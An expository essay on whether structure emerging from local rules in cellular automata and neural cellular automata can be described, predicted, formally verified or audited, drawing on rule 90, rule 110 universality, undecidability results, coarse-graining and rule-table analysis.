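# Whether structure that emerges from local interactions in learned systems can be interpreted and verified

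## What it means for structure to arise without a controller

Self-organisation is the appearance of order in a system whose parts respond to one another without central control. Starlings form flocks this way, and the cells of an embryo build a body. Computer scientists have studied artificial versions since the 1940s. More recently, they have begun to train these systems, using a learning procedure to search for the behaviour of the parts instead of programming it by hand.

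When structure arises without a controller, people who rely on the system have a harder time finding out why it did something. An ordinary program usually has a routine in charge, which they can read. A self-organising system has no such routine, and if it is also learned, it has no author who could explain its parts either. People may still be able to understand the structure that appears, and perhaps predict or check it, but this has to be established case by case.

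A local rule updates the state of one part of a system based on that part's own state and the states of a few neighbours. Emergent structure is order in the whole system that arises from interactions between its parts rather than from a controlling module, a part whose job is to direct the others.

### Three steps of rule 90

Emergent structure is easy to see in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example, but a single row of cells is enough. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. In rule 90, a cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

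Start with one live cell (a 1) in a row of zeros and apply the rule three times:

| Step | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At step 1 the cells on either side of the live one turn on, because each has a 1 on one side and a 0 on the other. The middle cell has a 0 on both sides, so it turns off. At step 2 the middle cell has a 1 on both sides, and the exclusive-or of 1 and 1 is 0, so it stays off while the live cells move outward. Step 3 has four live cells with gaps between them. Further steps, drawn one below another, form a Sierpiński triangle, a fractal of triangles nested inside triangles, although the rule contains nothing about triangles and each cell's next state depends only on the two cells beside it.

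It is easy to find the pattern a rule produces by running it, but much harder to find a rule that produces a given pattern. *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (Richardson, Antal and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because the space of possible rules is vast and several rules can give similar patterns. Even a two-dimensional grid of zeros and ones with a 3×3 neighbourhood, as in the Game of Life, has 2⁵¹² possible rules.

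### Learning the rule from the pattern

In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev of Google, with Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Michael Levin, found a practical way to work backwards from a wanted result to a local rule. Their article *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* introduced the neural cellular automaton (NCA), a cellular automaton whose local rule is a small neural network trained to produce that result. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025), Mordvintsev compares the task to wanting a cathedral but being allowed to design only the brick.

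Each cell in the 2020 system holds 16 numbers, known as channels. Three give its colour and one marks whether it is alive. The other twelve are hidden channels with no assigned meaning, which training is free to use as signals between cells. At each step, fixed filters measure how every channel changes across the cell's 3×3 neighbourhood, horizontally and vertically. Those measurements and the cell's own state go into a network of about 8,000 parameters, and the network returns a small change to each of the 16 numbers. Every cell uses the same network. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, write the general form as

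s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + f_φ[N(s_i(t))]

where s_i(t) is the state of cell i at step t, N(s_i(t)) is the state of its neighbourhood, and f_φ is the network with parameters φ.

Training begins from a grid with one live seed cell. The network runs for a random number of steps, and the program then compares the visible channels of the whole grid with a target picture, such as a lizard, and computes the mismatch as a single number, the loss. Backpropagation through all the steps works out how much each parameter contributed to the loss, and gradient descent shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the seed grows into a lizard.

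In the first version, some patterns died out and others kept growing when the team ran the grids past the number of steps used in training. The team then kept a pool of 1,024 grids and started many training runs from the grids that earlier runs had produced, so the rule had to maintain the picture as well as grow it. This was meant to make the target an attractor, a state or pattern to which a system returns after a disturbance. The lizard then regrew parts that the team had cut away, without any training for that, though other patterns trained with the same settings reacted quite differently. Recovery became more dependable once the team damaged some grids during training. In Rule 90, by contrast, if someone flips one cell in the row, the difference spreads outward as another triangle and the old pattern does not come back.

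### Four conditions for a process without a centre

"No controller" needs a stricter meaning before anyone can test for it. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, which asks whether something like grammar can form inside an NCA, gives four conditions:

1. Local connectivity: the state at a position depends only on a neighbourhood of fixed size, however large the system is.
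2. Rule sharing: every position uses the same update rule.
3. No external coordination: no outside algorithm decides the order of updates.
4. Simultaneous evolution: all positions update in parallel at the same time step.

Wei uses CKY, a standard algorithm for analysing sentences, as a contrast. CKY fills in a table with one entry for each stretch of the sentence, working from the shortest stretches to the longest. That order comes from outside the table, so the orderly result is designed rather than emergent.

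The fourth condition, that all cells update at once, requires a global clock, which Mordvintsev and his colleagues thought a self-organising system should do without. In their automaton, each cell skips an update with probability one half. Under a strict reading of Wei's list, rule 90 therefore qualifies and the original NCA does not. This looks more like a fault in the list than in the NCA. The first two conditions matter most, because they guarantee that one small rule, the same everywhere, accounts for everything the grid does.

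Many of the systems that people worry about have neither purely local interactions nor a single rule that all their parts follow. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) treats self-organisation as a spectrum and places most modern AI systems further towards the centralised end. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, lets one position in a text draw on distant positions in a single step, and its layers have different weights. In a group of AI agents, any member may be able to message any other, and each may have its own instructions. These systems are self-organising only in a looser sense: their parts interact widely, but nobody designed one of them to direct the rest. In a cellular automaton whose rule reaches only adjacent cells, influence travels at most one cell per step, which firmly limits which earlier events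 could have caused a later one. Evidence that relies on this limit can't be used for a transformer.

### Local operation, global training

Even a strictly local NCA is usually trained with global information. Each cell responds only to its neighbours when the NCA runs, but during training the loss compares the entire grid with a target that someone supplied, such as a picture of a lizard. Backpropagation then uses the errors from all the cells to update the one set of parameters they share.

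Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell generalise this in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). Physics and chemistry show "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Brains, economies and language models show "knowledge-in" emergence, in which the system draws its structure from a complex environment or from data. Rule 90 is an example of knowledge-out emergence, and a trained NCA is probably closer to knowledge-in. They also note that people seldom describe engineered systems as emergent, because the designers were aiming for the large-scale behaviour.

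The word "emergent" still partly fits a trained NCA, because a target usually specifies far less than the system ends up doing. The lizard picture specifies the colours of the finished grid but not the hidden channels. Wei's training signal specified even less, only one bit read from one corner cell. Nobody designed the organisation that the cells develop to meet the target, and that organisation is what emerges.

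A system whose cells update locally can still rely on steps that are not local. The NCAs of Etcheverry and her colleagues solve mazes, Sudoku boards and the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark with cells that respond only to their neighbours. For the ARC puzzles, though, every cell starts with the same learned description of the task. The cells also share a time signal during training, which is later replaced by a separate counter in each cell. When the researchers run many copies in parallel, they choose the final answer by majority vote or by average confidence over the whole board.

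### "Emergent abilities" are a different subject

Work on language models often uses "emergence" in a different sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022; the four conditions are Zichao Wei's) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example that Krakauer and colleagues repeat is three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

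Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of them come from the choice of metric, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose, for example, that an answer has four digits and counts only if all four are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 6%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores about 66%, so a steady rise in accuracy per digit can produce a jump in the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replies that some of the smoother metrics are wrong for multiple-choice questions, since a model can score better on them by spreading probability differently over the wrong answers.

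This dispute is separate from the question of local interaction, since an ability could appear abruptly in a system with a controller, and order could build up gradually in one without. Krakauer and colleagues say that emergence does not require abruptness. They require at least a coarse-graining, which replaces the detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still predicts what happens. Those variables are macro variables, quantities that describe the whole system or a large part of it and are computed from the states of the parts. Pressure is a macro variable of a gas, and the number of live cells is one for a row of rule 90.

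### Five questions that people run together

Someone who calls a self-organising system "interpretable" may be making any of five separate claims: that a person can describe its structure, find its causes by intervention, predict its behaviour, or verify a property for all cases, or that an outsider can audit the system.

Intervening means setting part of a running system to a chosen value and seeing what changes, while correlating means only observing which values occur together. Causal influence and correlation can each occur without the other, as rule 90 shows. In the pattern that grows from one live cell, the cells at −3 and +3 agree at every step because they share that seed as a cause, yet flipping one cannot affect the other in fewer than six steps. If the starting row is instead set by fair coin tosses, flipping a cell's left neighbour always flips the cell's next value, but knowing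 the left neighbour's value alone leaves that next value at even odds.

Mutual information measures this as the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The left and right neighbours each carry 0 bits about the cell's next value on their own, but together they carry 1 bit. Information that parts carry only jointly is called synergy. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) argues more generally, also using cellular automata, that predictive information and causal effect are distinct and that researchers have sometimes wrongly equated them.

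A ring of 21 cells under rule 90, again started from coin tosses, is enough to separate all five claims.

Under rule 90, each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours. Every old cell feeds into exactly two new ones, so from the first step onward the number of live cells is even, and all rows with an even number of live cells are equally likely. This is a complete statistical description of any single snapshot, but it does not reveal the causes, because a different rule, in which each cell becomes the exclusive-or of itself and its right neighbour, gives exactly the same statistics. Flipping one cell distinguishes the two rules, because under rule 90 the next row then differs at that cell's two neighbours and nowhere else.

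Knowing what causes an outcome does not guarantee being able to predict it. A cell's value at step 3 is the exclusive-or of the four starting cells one and three places away on either side. An observer who knows the rule but sees only three of these cells still has to guess the value.

Verification means showing that a stated property holds in every case covered by a model. An observer who can see every cell can predict any run without error, but that alone doesn't verify that a ring with at least one live cell never goes blank. The observer could predict a thousand random starts correctly and almost certainly find no exception. But if all 21 cells are live, every cell has two live neighbours and the ring is blank one step later. A short argument verifies the corrected property, that no other non-blank start ever goes blank. A row goes blank only if each cell's two neighbours agree, which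 on a ring with an odd number of cells forces all the cells to be equal. No row leads to the all-live one, since 21 is odd and every step produces an even number of live cells. So exactly one of the 2,097,151 non-blank starts ever goes blank.

That proof is about rule 90, but an auditor has to examine a machine that may not follow it. An audit examines a system or its records, during or after use, to answer stated questions. Suppose the owner provides one snapshot from each run, taken after the first step. A machine that instead drew a random row with an even number of live cells at every step would produce the same snapshots, and it could go blank at any step. The auditor could not tell the two machines apart from any number of such snapshots. The auditor needs consecutive rows or the rule itself, and access to either depends on the owner.

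## What can be derived or predicted from a local rule

The proof about the 21-cell ring was short because rule 90 is unusually simple. A local rule determines what will happen, and anyone can run it to see. But people usually want to learn about the outcome from the rule itself, either faster than by running it or for every possible start at once. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can do this for certain questions, though their results are narrower than they sound. Many rules have shortcuts, and for a few, a reader can find the large-scale structure in the rule table.

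Most of this work uses the 256 rules for a row of two-valued cells, which researchers call the elementary rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by taking a rule's eight outputs, in order from the neighbourhood 111 down to 000, and reading them as a binary number. Six of them matter here:

| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
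| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Rules that can carry out any computation

Under rule 110, a 0 in a row of 0s and 1s becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Small patterns drift across a regular background and change one another when they collide. With the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for translating any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into such a row.

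*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the two steps of Cook's proof that Rule 110 can run any program. First, a cyclic tag system, a simple scheme for rewriting a string of symbols, can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. Second, Rule 110 can simulate that cyclic tag system. Conway's Game of Life can also run any program.

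Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no algorithm solves every case of it. A starting row for rule 110 can encode any program, so it is also undecidable whether a given starting row will ever lead to a chosen pattern.

This result requires unlimited space. Cook's starting row is infinite, with one repeating pattern on the left, the encoded program in the middle and another repeating pattern on the right, so the proof doesn't cover rows that are blank apart from a few cells. The result also requires a question with no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever appear. Predicting generation 10,000 of a Life grid from generation 1 is decidable, because anyone can run the grid for 9,999 steps, although *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) uses this task to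 illustrate the halting problem. Even on an infinite row, a cell's value after t steps depends on only 2t + 1 starting cells, so it can also be computed.

Even those questions can be answered in particular cases. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) reports proofs about specific circuits built from Life patterns, including a circuit that runs the Game of Life inside the Game of Life. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, checked about 9,500 lines of formal definitions and argument. Exact guarantees are therefore possible for a carefully designed pattern, even when the rule can compute anything.

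On a finite grid with a deterministic rule, all these questions become decidable. A grid of n cells with k states each has kⁿ configurations, so every run eventually repeats one and cycles from then on. An algorithm can simulate the run until the first repeat and check each configuration for the pattern.

The number of configurations, kⁿ, grows very quickly with the number of cells. The ring of 21 cells has 2,097,152 configurations, which a laptop can check in moments. A ring of 100 cells has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. An NCA on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 channels, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power 2,097,152 configurations. Model-checking software can handle larger systems by checking many configurations together, but decidability in principle is no practical help for an NCA of that size.

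### Questions about all rules at once

In 1994 Jarkko Kari proved that every non-trivial property of the limit sets of cellular automata is undecidable. An automaton's limit set contains the configurations that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps. Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0, has a limit set containing only the blank row. The limit set of rule 90 on an infinite row contains every row, because every row has a predecessor. A property is non-trivial if some limit sets have it and others lack it. No algorithm can determine, for every rule, whether the rule's limit set has such a property.

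Kari's theorem has one exception if the number of states is fixed. An algorithm can determine whether a one-dimensional rule is surjective, meaning that every row has a predecessor. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) explains that this does not contradict Kari's theorem when the number of states may vary, because a surjective and a non-surjective rule can then share the same limit set, so surjectivity is not a property of the set. When the number of states is fixed, surjectivity is a property of the limit set, and the paper proves that it is the only non-trivial one an algorithm can decide. In two or more dimensions, surjectivity is undecidable.

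*Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves the same kind of theorem for the generic limit set, which describes where typical starting rows lead. Excluding unusual starting rows in this way therefore does not avoid undecidability. One undecidable property is nilpotency. An automaton is nilpotent if every starting row ends in the same uniform state, and no algorithm can decide for every rule whether it is nilpotent.

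Kari's theorem rules out a general method that takes any local rule and always returns a correct verdict about its long-run behaviour, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular rule. An engineer who has trained one NCA needs the answer for only one rule, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than its wording suggests. It also does not apply to the 256 elementary rules taken alone, since a finite list of answers would settle any property for all of them, if someone could work the answers out.

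### Whether running the rule is the fastest way

A question about a system's behaviour can be decidable and still take as long to answer as running the system. Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after t steps takes at least about as much work as going through all t steps. He sorted automata into four classes by their appearance. Class 1 settles into a uniform state, class 2 settles into stable or periodic patterns, class 3 looks random, and class 4 produces localised structures that move and interact. Based on numerical experiments, he conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

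People often cite this conjecture as if it were a theorem, but Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that even the definition of irreducibility needs repair. If it means that a program can reach state n only through the earlier states, a program could get around it by computing a slightly altered version of each state and correcting the last one, which is not a real shortcut. They instead call an automaton irreducible if every program that computes its nth state must produce, along the way, data from which each earlier state can be computed with little extra work. They prove that no program can then beat an efficient simulation by more than a constant factor. They leave open whether rule 30 or rule 110 meets this definition.

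Because rule 110 is universal, there are probably limits on how much its prediction can be sped up, but universality does not show that every step must be simulated. Cook reports that people first thought the rule would need exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine, until Neary and Woods showed that a polynomial number is enough. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that predicting rule 110 for t steps is therefore P-complete. This means that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can be turned into a prediction about rule 110. A method that used many processors to make the prediction in far fewer than t rounds would bring a similar speedup to all those problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Their doubt is well founded but unproven, and smaller speedups could exist even if they are right.

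Whether a system appears irreducible may also depend on how the problem is written. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with reducible rules and built an equivalent version that appeared irreducible. If a shortcut is that easy to hide, failing to find one in a complicated-looking system is weak evidence that none exists.

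### A shortcut for rule 90

Rule 90 draws an intricate pattern, yet it has a large shortcut, and the derivation takes three lines. Write sᵢ(t) for the value of cell i at step t and ⊕ for exclusive-or. The rule is

sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ₋₁(t) ⊕ sᵢ₊₁(t)

Applying it twice gives

sᵢ(t+2) = [sᵢ₋₂(t) ⊕ sᵢ(t)] ⊕ [sᵢ(t) ⊕ sᵢ₊₂(t)] = sᵢ₋₂(t) ⊕ sᵢ₊₂(t)

because the cell's own value appears twice, and any value exclusive-or itself is 0. After two steps, then, a cell is the exclusive-or of the cells two places away. Someone who looks only at every second cell, and only at every second step, sees rule 90 again.

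The same argument applies to the thinned-out row, so after four steps a cell is the exclusive-or of the two cells four places away, and after 2ᵏ steps, of the two cells 2ᵏ places away. To find a cell at any step, write the step number as a sum of powers of two and make one jump for each. Step 3 is 2 + 1, so four starting cells determined the value in the ring example. Step 1,000,000 is a sum of seven powers of two, so a cell there is the exclusive-or of 2⁷ = 128 starting cells. Simulating the same region step by step would take up to a trillion cell updates. For a start with a single live cell, Zwirn and Delahaye state that the work of finding the whole nth row grows in proportion to n by direct computation and to n² by simulation.

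The shortcut works because exclusive-or is a form of addition, in which the contributions of different cells combine without affecting one another. Eight elementary rules have this additive form. Rule 30 comes close, since its output is the exclusive-or of the left cell and "centre or right", but the "or" stops the terms from cancelling.

### Coarse-graining

The rule 90 shortcut is a case of something more general. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked in 2004 whether a complicated automaton might obey a simpler rule when someone looks at it less closely. Their letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and a longer paper from 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, give an exact test. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and choose a projection P that replaces each block by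 one value. Automaton B is a coarse-graining of automaton A if, for every starting row a,

P(f_A^N(a)) = f_B(P(a))

where f_A^N means N steps of A's rule and f_B means one step of B's. In other words, updating and then projecting gives the same result as projecting and then updating. If the equation holds for one coarse step it holds for any number, so anyone who cares only about the projected values can run B and forget A. For rule 90 with N = 2, P keeps one cell of each pair and B is rule 90 itself.

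Rule 146 looks random when it runs, but grouping its cells into blocks makes part of its behaviour predictable. Divide the cells into blocks of three, and label a block 1 if all three cells are 1 and 0 otherwise. Rule 146 gives a 1 only for the neighbourhoods 111, 100 and 001. Three adjacent 1s need three overlapping neighbourhoods from that list, and the only ones that fit together are 111, 111 and 111, which require five 1s in a row one step earlier. Three steps earlier, they require nine. A block is therefore all 1s after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start, so the block labels follow rule 128, with one step for every three steps of rule 146. Under rule 128 a run of 1s shrinks from both ends, which makes it easy to predict what happens to large solid regions in rule 146, though not the texture around them.

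The projection discards information that affects small-scale behavior. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a short segment of a rule 146 row without changing its projection. The difference between the two runs spread without limit, but their projections stayed the same. They call such discarded detail relevant, and call detail irrelevant if its effects die out after a few steps.

Another of their examples, Rule 184, has a coarse description that people can use directly. The rule is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is free. Grouping the cells into blocks of two and counting the cars in each block gives an exact three-state automaton, whose states correspond to empty road, mostly free-flowing traffic and jams.

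Israeli and Goldenfeld found projections like these by search. For blocks of N cells, they tabulated what N steps of the rule do to every combination of three neighbouring blocks. A candidate P fails if two combinations are the same after projection but their results are different after projection. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every projection onto two values, of which there are 65,534 at N = 4. They also tried the opposite approach, which loses as little information as possible. In this approach, they set two block states equal and merged any other states that had to be equal as a result, until the table was consistent or only one state remained.

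They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. In the transitions they mapped between elementary rules, the coarse rule never looked more complicated than the original.

Rule 110, which is universal, was among the 240 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained. One of its coarse-grainings leads to rule 0, which makes every cell blank after one step. Rule 110 never produces the string 01010, so that string can occur only in the starting row. Mapping 01010 to 1 and every other block of five cells to 0 therefore correctly predicts that 01010 will never appear in later rows, a result Israeli and Goldenfeld concede is trivial. They also found coarse-grainings of rule 110 that keep nearly all the detail, such as one that reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 states, but these are hardly simpler than the original.

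A universal automaton with 14 states, built by Albert and Culik, is a better example. When its cells are grouped into blocks of two, it projects onto a four-state automaton in which every cell keeps its value. This simpler automaton correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure. But Albert and Culik's construction leaves some entries in the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its value.

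These examples are consistent with the undecidability results, because knowing that 01010 is absent doesn't help determine whether the encoded program halts. They do show that a system that can compute anything may still be predictable in some respects. Whether those predictions are useful depends on the question, and the equation does not guarantee that the projections that pass the test are the ones anyone cares about.

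Earlier searches found no coarse-graining for sixteen elementary rules: 30, 45, 106, 154 and their mirror images and 0–1 reversals. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the exhaustive search for coarse-grainings between elementary rules to blocks of seven cells. Trying every projection at that size would take about 10²⁸ years at a thousand per second, so their program builds a projection one block at a time and abandons it at the first contradiction. They found 56 coarse-grainings that earlier maps lacked, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the sixteen rules. Whether these rules can be coarse-grained remains unknown, because nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

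Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that the remaining rules would also have valid projections at larger scales. They argued that the table for N steps on large blocks is enormous but has a short description, because a small program can generate it from the original rule. In samples of random rules, the share of tables with a valid projection rose toward 100% as their descriptions got shorter. This is numerical evidence for their conjecture, which they could not prove. It is also less encouraging than it sounds, because one way to succeed at large scales is to find a string that the rule never produces, as with 01010.

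### Finding structure from behaviour

Coarse-graining gives a simpler rule but doesn't by itself identify the structures in the pattern. Most methods for finding these structures infer them from recorded runs. *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* (Pita, 2026) reviews these methods before proposing an alternative.

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the epsilon-machine in 1989, the smallest finite-state machine that reproduces the statistical regularities in a set of observations. Applied to the rows of a cellular automaton, it picks out domains, stretches where a spatial pattern repeats and persists from one step to the next. The boundaries between domains often move through the row like particles, and when they meet they vanish or produce new ones. Researchers have described automata produced by evolutionary search in the same terms.

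Local causal states do this cell by cell. The past light cone of a cell contains all the earlier cells that could have influenced it, and the future light cone contains all the later ones that it could influence. Adam Rupe and Crutchfield put two past light cones in the same class if they give the same probabilities for what happens in the future light cone:

ℓ ~ ℓ′ if P(future | ℓ) = P(future | ℓ′)

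Each cell then gets the label of its class at every step. A region where one label repeats is a domain, and a small, persistent region where the labelling changes is a particle or something like it.

Joseph Lizier and colleagues measure how each cell stores, transfers and modifies information. Active information storage is the part of a cell's next state that can be predicted from its own past. Transfer entropy is the part that a neighbour adds, and information modification is the part that appears only when the two sources are combined. In their results for rule 18, cells inside domains are predictable mainly from their own past, while cells in particles depend on their neighbours.

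These methods need only observations, so they are useful when nobody can write out the rule table. However, they describe only the recorded runs and may miss a structure that forms only from rare starting states. The name "causal state" is also slightly misleading, because the classes are based on prediction rather than intervention. As the coin-toss example with rule 90 showed, a neighbour can completely control a cell's next value and still carry no information about it on its own.

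### Reading structure from the rule table

Pita's method runs in the other direction, from the rule table to the structure, without simulating anything. It starts by asking which inputs matter. Under rule 18, a cell that is 1 becomes 0 whatever its neighbours are, so the four table entries with a 1 in the centre shrink to the single pattern #1#, where # marks an irrelevant input. Logicians call a pattern of this kind, with as many irrelevant inputs as possible, a prime implicant. These are all of them for two rules:

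| Rule | Patterns that give 0 | Patterns that give 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0#0, 1#1, #1# | 001, 100 |
| 30 | 000, 1#1, 11# | 0#1, 01#, 100 |

Rules 18 and 30 both belong to class 3, and their output looks equally random. But one of rule 18's patterns has two irrelevant inputs, while none of rule 30's do. All six of rule 30's patterns specify the left-hand cell, because flipping that cell always flips the result.

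Researchers using the backward methods had already found a difference between rules 18 and 30. The random-looking output of rule 18 consists of a single domain, in which every second cell is 0 and the cells between can be 0 or 1, with particles that wander through it. Nobody has identified a domain for rule 30.

The table shows why the domain in rule 18 lasts. Suppose a row reads a, 0, b, 0, c. The cell holding b has a 0 on both sides, so it becomes 0 by the pattern 0#0. The 0 between a and b becomes 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The next row therefore again has a 0 in every second place, shifted by one, and each value in between is the exclusive-or of the two old values beside it. Inside its domain, rule 18 gives the same results as rule 90, so the rule 90 shortcut works there too.

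Pita wants a procedure that finds such things for any elementary rule. The neighbourhoods of two adjacent cells share two cells, so a pattern for one neighbourhood constrains the pattern for the other. A tile is a pair of patterns, one for a cell and one for the cell to its right, that do not require different values for any shared cell. For example, #1# and #1# form a tile. Each requires a 1 in a different shared cell and leaves the other unspecified, so Pita calls the tile decoupled. If both patterns specify the same shared cell, the tile is coupled. The patterns 001 and 100 do not form a tile in that order, because the first requires the shared cells to be 01 and the second requires them to be 10.

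A machine that Pita calls the tiling transducer joins the tiles. It reads one pattern at a time from left to right and stores two symbols, which record what the patterns so far require of the cells they share with the next one. It rejects any pattern that contradicts these requirements. For each cell it passes, it writes 0 or 1 if some pattern requires that value and # if none does. Each stored symbol can be one of three kinds, so the machine has at most nine memory states, few enough to draw its full diagram and look for loops. A loop that writes a # corresponds to an arrangement with free cells that can repeat indefinitely along the row.

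Rule 18 has such a loop, between the patterns 1#1 and #1#, but rule 30 has none. The rule 18 loop gives the sequence 1, #, 1, #. Pita matches it to the known domain by replacing each required input with the output of its pattern, which is 0, and each # with "either value". This is more a translation than a derivation. Under rule 18, a row that reads 1, anything, 1, anything becomes all 0s after one step, so the loop does not show how the domain persists. The short argument from the pattern 0#0 shows how it does.

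For each rule, Pita classifies all 16 possible windows of four neighbouring cells and counts each type. A window fixes the neighbourhoods of its two middle cells, and Pita assigns each of these cells the pattern with the most irrelevant inputs. Decoupling is forced if the two patterns share no needed cell, however ties between patterns are broken. Rule 18 has 11 windows where coupling is forced, 5 where decoupling is forced, and none where the result depends on how ties are broken. Rule 30 has 12 windows where coupling is forced, none where decoupling is forced, and 4 where the result depends on how ties are broken.

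Treating mirror images and 0–1 reversals as equivalent reduces the 256 rules to 88 classes. For each class, Pita ran 50 random starts on rings of 101 cells for 200 steps, discarded the first 50 steps, and measured the share of adjacent pairs that were forced-decoupled. The number of such windows in the table predicted this share with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical orderings. Other quantities from the table, such as the number of patterns, had rank correlations of at most 0.71.

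Much of that 0.89 follows from the definitions. The measured share is how often the listed windows occur, as Pita's equation shows. If all 16 windows were equally common in every rule, the share would be the length of the list divided by 16, and the correlation would be perfect however the rules behaved. The 22 classes with no such windows must score zero, and the nine with all 16 must score one. Among the 46 classes that have both a suitable loop and at least one such window, the correlation is 0.83. The informative cases are the exceptions, namely four rules that have two or more of the windows but in which none occur after the first steps, and two rules in which a single such window accounts for over 30% of pairs.

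It is also unclear how much the count reflects structure. In Pita's run of rule 18, 26.1% of pairs were forced-decoupled, and the pattern pair 0#0, 0#0 made up 25.4% of all pairs. Under the rule for choosing patterns, that pair occurs only where four neighbouring cells are all 0, so almost all the forced-decoupled pairs in rule 18 lie in blank stretches. Rule 90 scores as fully decoupled, although flipping one of its cells disturbs an ever-widening region. This is because the measure covers only the updates of adjacent cells, and under rule 90 the shared influence falls on cells two places apart. Rule 110 scores zero, although its particles are organised enough to compute. Pita says that the count measures neither the strength of influence nor Wolfram's class. The method of reading the table into patterns and tiles is exact and quick to check by hand, and it is probably a more lasting contribution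 than the correlation.

### From a rule table to a trained network

A trained NCA differs from these automata in ways that affect each method separately. Pita's method needs a table with one row for every possible neighbourhood. With two-valued cells and a 3×3 neighbourhood, that table has 512 rows. In the 2020 NCA, a neighbourhood holds 9 × 16 = 144 numbers, so even with each number rounded to 8 bits, the table would have 2¹¹⁵² rows. The overlaps are also harder to handle in two dimensions. Pita works out only the case of two states, one dimension and nearest neighbours, and notes that in two dimensions a single scan from left to right is not enough, because the patterns must fit together like a tiling of the plane.

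Irrelevant inputs are also harder to define when states are continuous. Under rule 18, the neighbours of a live cell have no effect on its next state. A neural network usually gives every input some effect, perhaps a tiny one, so an analyst has to choose a threshold below which an input counts as irrelevant. Many small effects can still add up over hundreds of steps.

A shortcut like rule 90's would still work if the network only multiplied its inputs by weights and added them, because each cell would contribute to the result independently. But such a network could not grow a lizard that stays the same size, because doubling every number in the seed would double every number in the result. The nonlinear steps that make the network useful also stop the terms from cancelling.

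Coarse-graining has the best prospects, if the match need not be exact. Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match because two-valued cells, unlike continuous ones, have no natural way to be slightly wrong. *Cellular Automata* (2026) describes the looser aim of finding block variables that evolve approximately as another automaton, possibly a random one, and adds that a good approximation often has to reproduce how distant cells vary together as well as their averages. The original NCA would require allowing for randomness in any case, because its cells skip half their updates by chance.

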